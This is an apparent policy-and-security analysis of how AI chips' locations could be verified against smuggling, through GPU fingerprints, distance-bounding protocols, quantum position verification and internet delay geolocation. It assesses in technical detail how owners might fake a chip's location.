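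James Petrie, a computing security specialist at the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the secret key is on the chip itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. But Tee and Happel (2026) note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing system to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access, so a well-equipped owner might be able to extract a key.

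Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would need 1,000 stolen keys to disguise 1,000 chips. Nvidia could revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only after somebody discovered the theft. Until then, the landmark would receive quick replies with valid signatures.

### Identifying chips by physical fingerprints

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by small physical differences that arise during manufacture, so that the check would not depend on a stored key. Their program makes the GPU's many parallel processing units race to read and increase a shared counter. The units reach the counter in an order that varies from chip to chip, and over many rounds these orders form a pattern that serves as the chip's fingerprint.

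A fixed fingerprint would be useless because the owner could record it and send the recording every time. The program therefore starts from a number called a seed, which controls what takes part in each race and how long it waits before joining. Each seed produces a different fingerprint from the same chip.

Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the program on it with many random seeds and store the resulting fingerprints. A landmark would send one of those seeds as its challenge, using each seed only once, then time the reply and compare its fingerprint with the stored one.

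Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 H200s rented through vast.ai, a cloud provider. They ran it ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. For every chip and seed, they stored eight of the ten fingerprints and tried to identify the chip from the other two by looking for the closest stored match.

A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Using the better match from two runs raised the rate to 100%, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%.

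These are good results for a first test, but a real check would be harder. The researchers matched each fingerprint to the closest of 24 known chips, whereas a landmark would also have to detect fingerprints from chips outside the register. Tee and Happel expect that telling more chips apart would require more runs. They have not yet established whether fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts or changes in temperature, or whether an owner could reproduce a chip's fingerprint by simulating the chip.

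The time needed to prepare seeds is also a practical limit. With eight stored runs per seed, preparing for one check a day over five years would take nearly 12 hours on each chip before sale.

The most serious problem for delay measurement is that each run takes about 2.9 seconds, equivalent to 290,000 km at fibre speed. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner might speed up the program and use the time saved to hide the extra delay from a longer distance. To make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Tokyo, the owner would have to cut the running time by about 1.4%. Tee and Happel do not report how much the running time normally varies.

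If a landmark instead timed a quick exchange and asked for the fingerprint afterwards, a nearby host could answer the timed challenges and get the fingerprint from a distant GPU. Signing a transcript afterwards has the same weakness.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* has this weakness too. Its fingerprint is a map of how long each part of the GPU takes to reach different areas of memory. On one chip under full load, the map hardly changed over six hours. The researchers argue that combining the map with network timing prevents a nearby machine from answering for a distant GPU. In their B200 test, however, the probes timed only the open network port, so the GPU did not have to respond before the timing ended.

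The evidence that these maps can tell chips apart is also limited. The researchers perfectly distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000, but these are different models. They acknowledge that this does not show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model, and they cite earlier fingerprinting research for that claim. The method would need this ability to detect an owner substituting one B200 for another.

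## Distance-bounding protocols and the formal limits of secure positioning

Cryptographers were studying how to stop a nearby machine from answering for a distant one long before anyone proposed locating AI chips by timing their replies. In one common example, a thief wants to open a door that uses contactless cards. The thief holds a radio device against the door's reader, while an accomplice holds another near the pocket of an employee across town. The devices relay messages between the reader and the employee's card, so the reader receives a genuine reply from a card that is far away.

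A *distance-bounding protocol* prevents this by timing a reply that depends on the card's secret. Papers on the subject call the landmark a "verifier" and the device it measures a "prover", which could be a card, a phone or a chip.

### Brands and Chaum's protocol

Brands and Chaum presented the first distance-bounding protocol at the Eurocrypt conference in 1993 (*Distance-Bounding Protocols*, 1994). It times single bits because sending and processing a longer message would take far longer than the signal's travel time over a few metres. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a nanosecond (ns) of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of 15 cm.

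The version for a prover that might itself cheat works like this:

1. The prover chooses a random string of *n* bits, *M*, and sends the landmark a *commitment* to it, such as a cryptographic hash. The commitment does not reveal *M*, but the prover cannot change *M* afterwards without the landmark noticing.
2. The landmark chooses its own random string of *n* bits, *C*, and keeps it secret.
3. In each of *n* rounds, the landmark sends the next bit of *C* and starts its clock. The prover compares this bit with the next bit of *M* and immediately returns 0 if they are the same or 1 if they differ. The landmark stops its clock.
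4. After the last round, the prover reveals *M* and signs a record of the challenges and replies.
5. The landmark checks the commitment, the signature and every reply, and confirms that each reply arrived within the time limit.

If *M* is 1011 and the challenges are 0, 1, 1 and 0, for example, the correct replies are 1, 1, 0 and 1.

Without the commitment, a distant prover could send random replies early, then choose an *M* that made them correct. The signature protects against a relay that sends the real prover guessed challenges in advance. If any guess is wrong, the prover's signed record will not match the challenges the landmark sent.

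A cheater has a 1/2 chance of guessing each bit, so the chance of guessing all *n* bits is (1/2)^*n*. With 20 rounds, this is about one in a million. The landmark has to time every round, because a single quick reply might be a lucky guess. When each challenge is a long random number, the landmark can rely on the fastest reply alone.

### Hancke and Kuhn's simpler version

Hancke and Kuhn (2005) designed the protocol in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* for radio-frequency identification (RFID) tokens, including contactless cards that draw their power from the reader. Such a card can take several milliseconds to calculate a cryptographic reply, so the protocol has it do this calculation before the timing starts.

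The card and the landmark share a secret key. The landmark sends a number it has never used before, and both sides combine it with the key to calculate the same two strings of *n* bits. In each timed round, the landmark's challenge bit tells the card which string to use. The card returns the next bit of that string and erases the corresponding bit of the other. If the strings are 1001 and 0111, and the challenges select the first, second, first and first string, the replies are 1, 1, 0 and 1.

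A relay attacker can question the card slightly early, using guessed challenges. Half the time the guess is right, and the attacker already has the correct reply when the landmark asks for it. Otherwise the card has erased the bit that the attacker needs, but the attacker can still guess it with a 1/2 chance of success. The chance of passing a round is therefore

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

A dishonest card acting alone has the same chance. On average, the two strings have the same bit in half the positions, and there the card can reply early without knowing the challenge. In the other positions it has to guess.

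| Rounds | Brands and Chaum, (1/2)^*n* | Hancke and Kuhn, (3/4)^*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 18 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 315 |
| 50 | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 1.8 million |

Hancke and Kuhn's protocol needs 49 rounds to give the same protection as 20 rounds of Brands and Chaum's, but the card doesn't have to make a commitment or sign anything at the end. Hancke and Kuhn also designed it to tolerate some wrong bits in the timed rounds, which is useful on a noisy radio link. However, only people who trust the landmark have reason to believe the result.

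### Ways to cheat

Researchers usually test these protocols against four kinds of cheating. The definitions of the last two follow Baghernejad (2014).

- *Distance fraud*: a dishonest prover, acting alone, makes itself appear closer than it is.
- *Mafia fraud*: an attacker relays messages between the landmark and an honest prover that is far away.
- *Terrorist fraud*: a dishonest prover that is far away helps an accomplice near the landmark to pass the check.
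- *Distance hijacking*: a dishonest prover exploits honest provers near the landmark to make the landmark believe that it is where they are.

Both protocols limit distance fraud and mafia fraud to the odds above, but neither prevents terrorist fraud. In Brands and Chaum's protocol, a distant prover can give *M* to its accomplice before the timing starts. The accomplice answers every round correctly and on time, then sends the challenges back for the prover to sign. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the prover can give the accomplice the two strings. The accomplice never learns the long-term key, so the prover risks very little by helping. Hancke and Kuhn assume that nobody colludes this way.

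If a host in Tokyo answers for a chip in Shanghai that follows the protocol correctly, the attack is mafia fraud. If the chip's owner can make it release its timed replies to the host in advance, the attack is terrorist fraud, and the host will pass the location check.

### Verifying a position with three landmarks

A distance bound from one landmark places the prover somewhere inside a circle. In *Secure Positioning in Wireless Networks*, Čapkun and Hubaux (2006) showed how three landmarks can verify the prover's position using a method they call *verifiable multilateration*. The method requires the prover to be a single device inside the triangle formed by the landmarks.

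Each of three landmarks runs a distance-bounding protocol with the prover. A central authority finds the point that best fits the three distances. The authority accepts this point if it lies inside the triangle formed by the landmarks and its distance from each landmark matches the measured distance within a set tolerance.

The method works because the prover can lengthen a measured distance by delaying its reply, but cannot shorten one. Suppose it is at point P and claims to be at Q, somewhere else in the triangle. The perpendicular bisector of PQ separates the points closer to P from those closer to Q. If all three landmarks were on P's side, the whole triangle would be too, including Q, which is impossible. At least one landmark must therefore be closer to Q than to P, and to support its claim the prover would have to answer that landmark sooner than the speed of light allows.

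This argument requires Q to be inside the triangle, but P can be anywhere, so a prover outside the triangle cannot fake a position inside it either. If Q is outside, all three landmarks can be closer to P than to Q, and the prover can then fake Q just by delaying its replies.

For example, landmark B is 800 m east of landmark A, and landmark C is 600 m north of A. One prover is inside the triangle they form, 300 m east and 200 m north of A, and claims to be 100 m farther east. Another is outside the triangle, 300 m east and 100 m south of A, and claims to be 300 m farther south.

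| Position | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside: true | 361 m | 539 m | 500 m |
| Inside: claimed | 447 m | 447 m | 566 m |
| Outside: true | 316 m | 510 m | 762 m |
| Outside: claimed | 500 m | 640 m | 1,044 m |

The inside prover can lengthen its distances to A and C, but it would have to shorten its distance to B by 91 m, which means replying about 0.6 microseconds too soon. The outside prover only needs to lengthen all three distances, so it can make its false position fit perfectly. The authority therefore rejects any position outside the triangle. In three dimensions, the method needs four landmarks, which form a triangular pyramid.

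The tolerance gives a dishonest prover some room to misstate its position. Using published measurements of a radio tag at distances of up to 50 m, Čapkun and Hubaux calculated that the standard deviation of the position was under 0.5 m in the middle of the triangle and about 1 m near the landmarks at its corners. They set the tolerance at three standard deviations, or about 3 m near the landmarks, so that the authority would rarely reject an honest device.

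The distance-bounding step also has to resist guessing. Čapkun and Hubaux's version sends the whole challenge and then the whole reply, instead of exchanging them one bit at a time. *So Near and Yet So Far* (Clulow, Hancke and colleagues, 2006) showed that a dishonest prover could gain time by guessing some reply bits and sending them early.

Cloning is a more fundamental problem. An attacker who has three devices with the same key can put one near each landmark. Because each clone is so close to its landmark, it can delay its reply to match any distance the attacker chooses. The three clones look like a single device to the landmarks, and the attacker can make that device appear to be anywhere in the triangle. Čapkun and Hubaux suggest making devices tamper-proof or identifying each one by the unique characteristics of its radio signal.

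### The impossibility theorem of 2009

*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proved that, without some extra assumption, no protocol can use a device's position as its only credential, with no key, password or other secret.

Chandran and colleagues call their standard model the "Vanilla model". In it, landmarks at known points can communicate secretly with each other, and all messages travel at the speed of light. The attackers can place several devices anywhere except at the claimed position, and these devices also share a secret channel. Chandran and colleagues proved that no protocol can then distinguish an honest prover at the claimed position from colluding devices elsewhere, even if the attackers' computers cannot break ordinary encryption.

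The proof is an attack that works on any protocol. It uses a sphere around the claimed position P, small enough that no landmark is inside it. For each landmark, one colluder sits where the straight line from that landmark to P crosses the sphere. Each colluder intercepts its landmark's messages shortly before they would have reached P and shares them with the others.

Suppose two landmarks are 1,800 m apart and P is halfway between them. The colluders are 300 m on either side of P, a distance light covers in 1 microsecond (µs). Landmark 1 sends a challenge at time zero:

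- At 2 µs, the challenge reaches the nearer colluder, who forwards it to the other.
- At 3 µs, it would have reached an honest prover at P.
- At 4 µs, it reaches the second colluder. The first has waited until now before using it.
- Both colluders calculate the answer that an honest prover would have given, and each sends it to the nearer landmark.
- At 6 µs, the answers reach both landmarks.

An honest prover would have answered at 3 µs, and its reply would have reached each landmark 3 µs later, also at 6 µs. The colluders have all the messages 1 µs later than an honest prover would, but their replies take 1 µs less to reach the landmarks. Since no two points on the sphere are farther apart than its diameter, the colluders can always share messages in time. If they all need to make the same random choices, they can agree on them in advance.

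The attack needs at most one colluder for each landmark, so adding landmarks makes it more expensive but does not stop it.

However, the colluders cannot be just anywhere. *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the target is halfway between two landmarks, the colluders must be inside an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains both landmarks and is longer than the distance between them. A quick reply therefore proves that some machine is nearby, even without a secret key, but it does not show which machine, or that it is at the claimed position.

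### Limiting what attackers can store

Chandran and colleagues got around their own theorem by assuming that attackers can store only part of a very large message as it passes. They call this assumption the bounded storage model, or bounded retrieval in the full version of the paper.

In one dimension, the prover claims to be at a point P between two landmarks. Landmark 1 broadcasts an enormous random string, and Landmark 2 sends a short key, timed so that the string and the key reach P together. The key determines which parts of the string the prover must use in its answer. An honest prover at P can therefore answer immediately, without storing the whole string.

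An attacker between Landmark 1 and P sees the string before the key arrives and cannot store enough of it to answer later. An attacker on the other side of P gets the key early but the string late, so their answer reaches Landmark 1 too late. The three-dimensional version uses four landmarks and a chain of keys, in which each large string produces the key for the next.

Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues (2017) point out in *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* that the security proofs need another strong restriction, which is that an attacker cannot compute joint functions of their inputs.

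The storage limit is hard to justify for AI chips. A 100-gigabit-per-second network link carries only 125 megabytes in 10 ms, which any server can store. For the limit to hold, the landmarks would have to send far more data than a data centre could record, and the chip would have to process it without noticeable delay.

### Quantum position verification

Colluders can defeat the ordinary protocols by copying a message and passing it on. Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, so researchers have tried encoding part of the challenge in such a state.

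In a common version, Landmark 1 sends the prover a photon whose polarisation represents a 0 or a 1 in one of two bases (ways of encoding the bit). The prover must know the basis to read the bit reliably. Both landmarks also send ordinary bits that together determine the basis, and these reach the claimed position at the same time as the photon. The prover measures the photon and immediately sends the result to both landmarks.

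A colluder near Landmark 1 can intercept the photon but doesn't yet know which basis to measure it in. If the colluder waits for the missing bits from Landmark 2, the result will get back to Landmark 2 too late. Measuring immediately means guessing the basis, and a wrong guess often gives a wrong result, so over many rounds the errors reveal the fraud.

Quantum physics also lets the colluders prepare *entangled* particles in advance. The results of measuring these particles are linked more strongly than ordinary shared information would allow. In *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography*, Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues proved that colluders with unlimited entanglement can break any scheme of a very general form, using only one round of ordinary communication with each other. They also proved that secure schemes are possible if the colluders share no entanglement.

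Newer schemes therefore try to make the attack too resource-intensive to carry out. In some, the honest prover handles one photon per round, while the attackers need more entanglement as the number of ordinary challenge bits grows.

Experiments have begun only recently. *Towards experimental demonstration of quantum position verification using true single photons* (2025), from Leiden, reported initial results, and two fuller experiments followed in 2026.

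In *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*, Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (2026) placed a prover between two landmarks 2 km apart and verified its position to within 75 m. They used weak laser pulses, which are easier to make than single photons. These pulses sometimes contain several photons, which an attacker could separate and measure in different ways, so their security analysis assumes attackers always succeed on multi-photon pulses.

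Because every source of delay had to be tiny, Fan-Yuan and colleagues sent the ordinary bits through hollow-core fibre and stored a random table of bases in a terabit of fast memory, so the prover could look up the right basis for each challenge. The lookup took 117 ns, the longest delay they list. They used 10 million rounds, which takes about 5 seconds at their rate of 2 million a second.

The security is harder to increase. With 40 challenge bits per round, their formula for the resources an attacker needs gives only about five entangled quantum bits per round. Doubling that to ten would take 60 challenge bits, and a random table of that size would need about a million times as much memory. Even five per round would be demanding for an attacker today, who would need 10 million every second, but better quantum hardware could change that.

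Kavuri and colleagues took a different approach that does not require the landmarks to trust the quantum equipment. One landmark and the prover each measure one particle from an entangled pair. If their results pass a Bell test, a statistical check for correlations that no prearranged answers could produce, the landmarks can conclude that somebody carried out a quantum measurement in the target region.

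Kavuri and colleagues ran this protocol 335 times over two days, with landmarks 195 m apart. Even against colluding attackers, it confined the prover to a volume 4.53 times smaller than a non-quantum protocol with the same delays could. The security proof assumes that attackers share very little entanglement beforehand, but they show that longer challenges would protect against attackers with more. Their method also tolerates lost and slow quantum signals, so it could in principle work over much longer distances.

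None of this is close to being practical for AI chips. The data centre would need quantum measuring equipment, and that equipment would have to be inside the chip or linked to it in a way the owner could not fake. Otherwise the landmarks would verify the equipment's position instead of the chip's.

### What a secret that cannot be copied changes

The 2009 attack works because each colluder can run its own copy of the honest prover. If a correct reply requires a secret that only one device holds, only one colluder can produce that reply.

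In the example with two landmarks 1,800 m apart, suppose the only genuine device is with the colluder 600 m from Landmark 1. The device can answer Landmark 1 on time, but it is 1,200 m from Landmark 2, so a challenge from Landmark 2 takes at least 8 µs to reach it and return. An honest prover at P would have answered in 6 µs. The second colluder is close enough to Landmark 2 to answer on time but does not have the secret.

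Chandran and colleagues note that giving every prover unclonable, tamper-proof hardware avoids the problem of multiple clones, but they set this option aside because they wanted position to be the only credential. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out chip location checks that use a signing key.

With such a secret, a correct reply proves that the device itself was within the distance bound at some moment during the exchange. This requires several assumptions:

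- Only one device holds the secret, and nobody can extract it or use it without that device.
- The timed reply depends on both the secret and the challenge, and the device does not release anything in advance that would let another machine answer.
- The challenge is too long and unpredictable for anybody to guess the reply.
- The landmark's position and clock are accurate, and its operator is honest.
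- No signal available to the owner travels faster than the assumed top speed, and no device of that model can process a challenge in less than the time deducted for it.

For AI chips, the hardest of these to guarantee is probably that nobody can extract the secret. O'Gara and colleagues say more research is needed on protection against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states.

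Confirming the device's exact position would still require verifiable multilateration, with the device inside the triangle and distances accurate enough to match a single point.

### Why internet timing proves less

The protocols of Brands and Chaum and of Hancke and Kuhn assume that the landmark can time individual signals precisely. Hancke and Kuhn argue that ordinary software can't do this, because error correction, retransmission and other processing have obscured a message's arrival time before the software receives it. They propose timing signals in the radio hardware, to less than a microsecond. A landmark that times internet messages has to accept excess delays of milliseconds, thousands of times longer.

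This slack does at least let a landmark send the whole challenge at once instead of in one-bit rounds. A 256-bit challenge takes only about 26 ns to send over a 10-gigabit link. An owner who guessed part of a reply and sent it early might gain a few metres, which is negligible against a distance bound of hundreds of kilometres.

This is a much bigger problem for verifiable multilateration. Suppose the distances in the earlier triangle example are in kilometres instead of metres. An honest chip is 361 km from A, 539 km from B and 500 km from C. Because of indirect cables, the landmarks might measure distance bounds of 830, 860 and 1,500 km. All three bounds are correct, but no point inside the triangle comes close to matching them. With a strict tolerance, the verifier would reject this honest chip, while a tolerance of hundreds of kilometres would let a dishonest owner claim many other positions.

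Assuming a typical internet speed would not solve this, because an owner with a faster connection could then make the chip appear closer than it is, which the method depends on being impossible. In *Internet Location Verification*, Abdou (2015) found that dishonest internet users could both increase and decrease the delays that common geolocation methods measure, and use this to control the location those methods returned. Signed challenges still guarantee an upper bound on the chip's distance from each landmark, calculated at the fastest speed available to the owner, but they do not guarantee its position.

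## Combining several distances into a region

A distance bound places a chip somewhere within a circle around a landmark, and combining several bounds can narrow down its position. If a chip is within 900 km of one landmark and 700 km of another, it must be where the two circles overlap.

*Constraint-based geolocation* uses this principle to locate computers on the internet. Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues (2004), in *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, developed it for uses such as targeted advertising and regional limits on online content. It works like this:

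1. Each landmark measures its delay to all the other landmarks.
2. The verifier uses these measurements to work out how delay relates to distance for each landmark. This is the *calibration*.
3. Each landmark measures its delay to the target, and the verifier converts that delay into a distance.
4. The verifier draws a disc of that radius around each landmark and finds the region where all the discs overlap.
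5. It reports this region, with the centre as its best guess of the target's position.

A verifier could skip the calibration and convert every millisecond of round-trip time into 100 km, the physical limit in fibre. Gueye and colleagues call this relationship the "baseline". They rejected it because real delays are so much longer than the physical minimum that the overlap would often be too large to be useful.

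### Fitting the bestline

To calibrate a landmark, Gueye and colleagues plot its distance to each of the other landmarks against the delay. They then draw a straight line, the "bestline", as close as possible to the points without going above any of them:

RTT = *b* + *m* × distance

The slope *m* cannot be less than the baseline's 0.01 ms per km, because that would mean a signal faster than light in fibre. The intercept *b* cannot be negative, because it represents a delay that affects every measurement from that landmark regardless of distance, such as one caused by a slow access link. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the line that meets these conditions with the smallest total vertical gap to the points.

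Suppose a landmark called North has timed five others, with these invented results:

| Distance from North | Measured RTT | RTT on the bestline |
|---|---|---|
| 200 km | 8 ms | 5 ms |
| 300 km | 7 ms | 7 ms |
| 500 km | 14 ms | 11 ms |
| 800 km | 17 ms | 17 ms |
| 1,000 km | 26 ms | 21 ms |

The bestline passes through the points at 300 km and 800 km. It has an intercept of 1 ms and rises by 1 ms every 50 km. To convert a target's delay into a distance, the verifier subtracts 1 ms and multiplies the remainder by 50 km per ms. A 10 ms round trip therefore gives a radius of 450 km, compared with 1,000 km from the physical limit.

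The bestline follows the fastest connections that the landmark has measured, because an ordinary best-fit line would run through the middle of the points and underestimate many of the distances. *Smartphone-based geolocation of Internet hosts* (2021) explains that the method treats the resulting distance as an upper bound because errors in measuring delay always make it longer. But that argument only justifies the baseline. If a target has a better connection than any of the other landmarks, it can reply sooner than the bestline predicts, and the radius will then be too short.

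### A worked example with three landmarks

Two landmarks, North and South, are 800 km apart on a flat map, and a third, West, is 300 km west of their midpoint. A straight border runs north to south, 200 km east of the midpoint, and everything east of it is restricted. For simplicity, all three landmarks have the same bestline.

One chip is at the midpoint, its permitted location. Another is 100 km inside the restricted country, directly east of the midpoint. The table shows this diverted chip twice, once with an ordinary connection and once with a faster one. All the delays are invented.

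| | Permitted chip | Diverted chip, ordinary link | Diverted chip, fast link |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTT to North and to South | 10 ms | 12 ms | 9.5 ms |
| RTT to West | 8 ms | 14 ms | 10 ms |
| Physical limits: radius around North and South | 1,000 km | 1,200 km | 950 km |
| Physical limits: radius around West | 800 km | 1,400 km | 1,000 km |
| Physical limits: eastern edge of the overlap | 300 km past the border | 900 km past the border | 500 km past the border |
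| Bestline: radius around North and South | 450 km | 550 km | 425 km |
| Bestline: radius around West | 350 km | 650 km | 450 km |
| Bestline: eastern edge of the overlap | 150 km short of the border | 150 km past the border | 56 km short of the border |

The physical limits do not clear the chip in any of these cases. This is correct for the diverted chip, but it also leaves the permitted chip under suspicion. Using the bestline shrinks the permitted chip's overlap from about 1.3 million km² to about 19,000 km², which clears it. The centre of the smaller region is about 50 km from the chip.

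The diverted chip is 500 km from North and South, so the bestline predicts that their replies will take at least 11 ms. Over the fast link, the replies arrive after 9.5 ms, and the verifier calculates radii of only 425 km. West's radius is also 150 km too short. The discs still overlap, but only in a small region around the midpoint, 300 km from the chip. A verifier that trusted this region would clear a chip in the restricted country. This does not require an exotic link, because 9.5 ms is still nearly twice the time light would need for the round trip in a straight fibre.

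If the link were even faster, at 8 ms, the discs around North and South would have radii of 350 km and would not meet, so there would be no region to report. Gueye and colleagues consider this useful, because giving no answer can be better than giving a very inaccurate one. But when the distances come from fitted lines, an empty overlap could mean either that the data contain a mistake or that the chip has a good connection, and it is hard to tell which. If the distances come from physical limits, an empty overlap always means that something is wrong, such as a landmark's recorded position or its clock.

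Gueye and colleagues thought it very unlikely that some discs would be too small to contain the target while others were large enough that all the discs still overlapped, but in the wrong place. They expected calibration against many landmarks to reflect actual network conditions.

### How well the method performed

Gueye and colleagues tested the method on 42 computers in Western Europe and 95 in the continental United States, all with known positions. Each computer took a turn as the target while the others in its set served as landmarks. The delays came from ten weeks of measurements in Europe and one day in the United States, in the winter of 2002–03.

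The median distance between the centre of the region and the target was 22 km in Europe and 95 km in the United States. One in five estimates was off by more than 134 km in Europe and 277 km in the United States. About 80% of the regions in the United States were smaller than 100,000 km², an area slightly larger than Portugal. In Europe, 80% were no larger than 10,000 km².

The region contained the target every time, but this seems to follow from the procedure. As Gueye and colleagues describe it, they fitted each landmark's line to all the other computers in the set, then used those same computers as targets. A line that stays below a computer's own measurement cannot underestimate the distance to that computer. The result therefore does not show whether the bestline would be safe for a target left out of the fitting.

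Some regions were large because all the measured traffic had passed through the same place. Traffic to a computer in Porto apparently went through Lisbon first, which added about 5 ms to every delay. The delays from the other landmarks therefore resembled those for a computer in Lisbon with a slower connection, and the resulting region around Lisbon covered about 57,000 km², two-thirds the size of Portugal. Seattle had the same effect on the results for computers in Pullman, Washington, and Bozeman, Montana. A data centre with only one route to the internet would present the same problem, and adding landmarks at the far end of that route would not solve it.

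A Stanford University class repeated the study in 2018 and obtained similar results, according to a note in the bibliographic entry for Gueye and colleagues' paper. In *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (2018), Weinberg, Cho and colleagues tested three published algorithms and two variants of their own across the world. They were checking the locations of proxy servers, which relay users' traffic and let users appear to be in another country. One-third of the 2,269 servers were definitely not in the countries their operators advertised. Checking an advertised location is closer to the anti-smuggling task than finding a computer from scratch, because the check only has to show that the claimed country is impossible.

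### Other ways to turn delays into a position

Constraint-based geolocation was partly a response to GeoPing, an older method that matches delays instead of calculating distances. GeoPing measures the delays between the target and a set of measuring machines, finds the reference computer with the most similar delays, and assigns the target that computer's known location. If the target's delays are 10, 20 and 30 ms, for example, and a computer in Munich has delays of 11, 19 and 31 ms, GeoPing might place the target in Munich. It can only choose places where it has a reference computer. In the tests by Gueye and colleagues, similar methods had median errors of about 100 km in Europe and 150 km in the United States.

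Topology-based geolocation, which Katz-Bassett and colleagues proposed in 2006, locates the routers along the way as well as the target. It measures the delays between neighbouring routers and looks for the arrangement of routers and target that best fits all the delays. This can help when a message takes a long detour, because the method can place the detour on the map instead of counting it all as distance to the target. However, Wong, Stoyanov and Sirer point out in *Octant* that the calculation minimises the average error over all the machines, so it may move the target away from its true position to make the routers fit better.

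Wong and colleagues' own method, Octant, finds a minimum distance for each delay as well as a maximum. It reads both from a boundary drawn around the landmark's calibration points. With North's five measurements, a 17 ms reply would put the target between 600 and 800 km away, so the landmark would contribute a ring instead of a disc. The ring's inner edge is unsafe to use for AI chips, because an owner could delay the replies until the ring excluded the chip's true location.

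Octant also estimates how much delay each machine's own connection adds. Suppose round trips take longer than the distance explains by 3 ms between North and South, 4 ms between North and West, and 5 ms between South and West. The only values that fit all three are 1 ms for North, 2 ms for South and 3 ms for West. The same kind of calculation gives the delay added by the target's connection.

Routers on the path then serve as extra landmarks. Many have names that contain a city, and Octant can estimate the positions of others from their delays. It can also remove oceans and uninhabited areas from the result.

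Because some of this information will be wrong, Octant gives each piece a weight, with much lower weights for landmarks with longer delays. It adds up the weights where areas overlap and keeps the areas with the highest totals, so a single bad measurement cannot leave the region empty. This is sensible when every constraint could be wrong, but estimates should never override a true physical limit, however many of them conflict with it.

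Wong and colleagues tested Octant in North America in 2006. In one test, 51 computers on the PlanetLab research network took turns as targets. In another, 32 PlanetLab computers located 53 public servers run by companies and universities. They compared Octant with GeoPing, with GeoTrack (which relies on router names) and with a method they call GeoLim, whose description matches constraint-based geolocation:

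| Method | Median error, PlanetLab | Worst error, PlanetLab | Median error, public servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octant | 35 km | 278 km | 40 km |
| GeoLim | 143 km | 620 km | 90 km |
| GeoPing | 109 km | 1,724 km | 249 km |
| GeoTrack | 156 km | 4,360 km | 80 km |

GeoLim failed to locate about 30% of the PlanetLab targets because its discs had no common overlap. Its regions also became less reliable as Wong and colleagues added landmarks, since each new landmark added another chance of underestimating a distance. Both results are strong evidence against treating fitted distances as limits. With physical limits, adding an accurate landmark can only shrink the region or leave it unchanged, and can never exclude the target.

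Octant's regions contained the target more than 90% of the time when it used more than 15 landmarks. Wong and colleagues left out public servers whose stated positions broke the speed-of-light limit or disagreed with a commercial location database. They had good reason to doubt those positions, but the database check may have removed some targets that were hard to locate.

In *Spotter*, Laki, Matray and colleagues (2011) found that delay and distance follow much the same statistical pattern for every landmark. They therefore pool all the calibration measurements to build one model instead of fitting a separate line for each landmark. The model gives the probability of each distance for a given delay, and combining these probabilities across landmarks produces a map of more and less likely locations. They report that pooling makes the method less sensitive to measurement errors and indirect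 routes. They tested it on PlanetLab computers and on a set of more than 23,000 routers with known locations.

Kallus, Hága and colleagues (2011), in *Complex Geography of the Internet Network*, used Spotter to study the lengths of internet links. Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel out in that kind of research, but not in a decision about one chip. The verifier would also have to choose how low the probability that a chip is in China must be to clear it, and that probability would be based on data from ordinary machines whose owners were not trying to hide anything.

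### Why the median error says little about a border

A low median error doesn't show that a method can reliably distinguish Gdańsk from Kaliningrad, about 100 km away, because some errors are much larger than the median. In Gueye and colleagues' European test, the median error was 22 km, but a fifth of the errors were larger than 134 km. Octant's median error on PlanetLab was 35 km, and its largest was 278 km.

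The direction of an error also matters, but error figures normally include only the distance. If a permitted chip is 50 km from a border, an error of 200 km away from the border is harmless, while an error of 60 km towards it puts the chip in the wrong country.

A single-point estimate, usually the centre of the region, can be on the permitted side of the border when the chip is not. In the worked example, the fitted region for the diverted chip with the ordinary link contains the chip's true location, but the centre of that region is about 200 km inside permitted territory. Anybody who used only the centre would clear the chip, even though the region crosses the border.

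Finally, a median depends on which machines the researchers tested. Gueye and colleagues warn against extending their results to other parts of the internet, because their two regions had good connections and a close relationship between delay and distance. Most of the targets in these studies were research machines whose operators weren't trying to mislead anyone about their location, and they were often on the same kind of network as the landmarks. A smuggled chip is likely to have a different connection, perhaps one that its owner chose to hide where it is.

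A regulator would need to know how often the method clears chips that are across the border, and how often it fails to clear chips that are not. A median error is not enough to calculate either rate. If the verifier clears chips only when the physical limits exclude every restricted place, the typical error of the centre does not matter. Fitted regions could still help the verifier decide which uncleared chips to investigate first.

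### Speed-of-light discs around rented GPUs

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* applies the simpler approach to real AI hardware. It draws a disc around each landmark, with a radius calculated from the fastest round-trip time and the speed of light in fibre, without using bestlines. It rejects any claimed location outside the overlap of the discs.

The test whose smallest disc had a radius of 3,168 km was an early one, on a machine that the cloud provider said was in Sofia, Bulgaria. To see how much the overlap excluded, they tried a list of false locations ("decoys"):

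| Candidate location | Farthest outside any disc | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 13,191 km | Rejected |
| Buenos Aires | 8,416 km | Rejected |
| Singapore | 6,960 km | Rejected |
| São Paulo | 6,756 km | Rejected |
| Tokyo | 6,090 km | Rejected |
| San Francisco | 6,051 km | Rejected |
| Johannesburg | 5,483 km | Rejected |
| Mumbai | 3,264 km | Rejected |
| New York | 3,158 km | Rejected |
| Reykjavik | 0 km | Accepted |
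| Sofia (claimed) | 0 km | Accepted |

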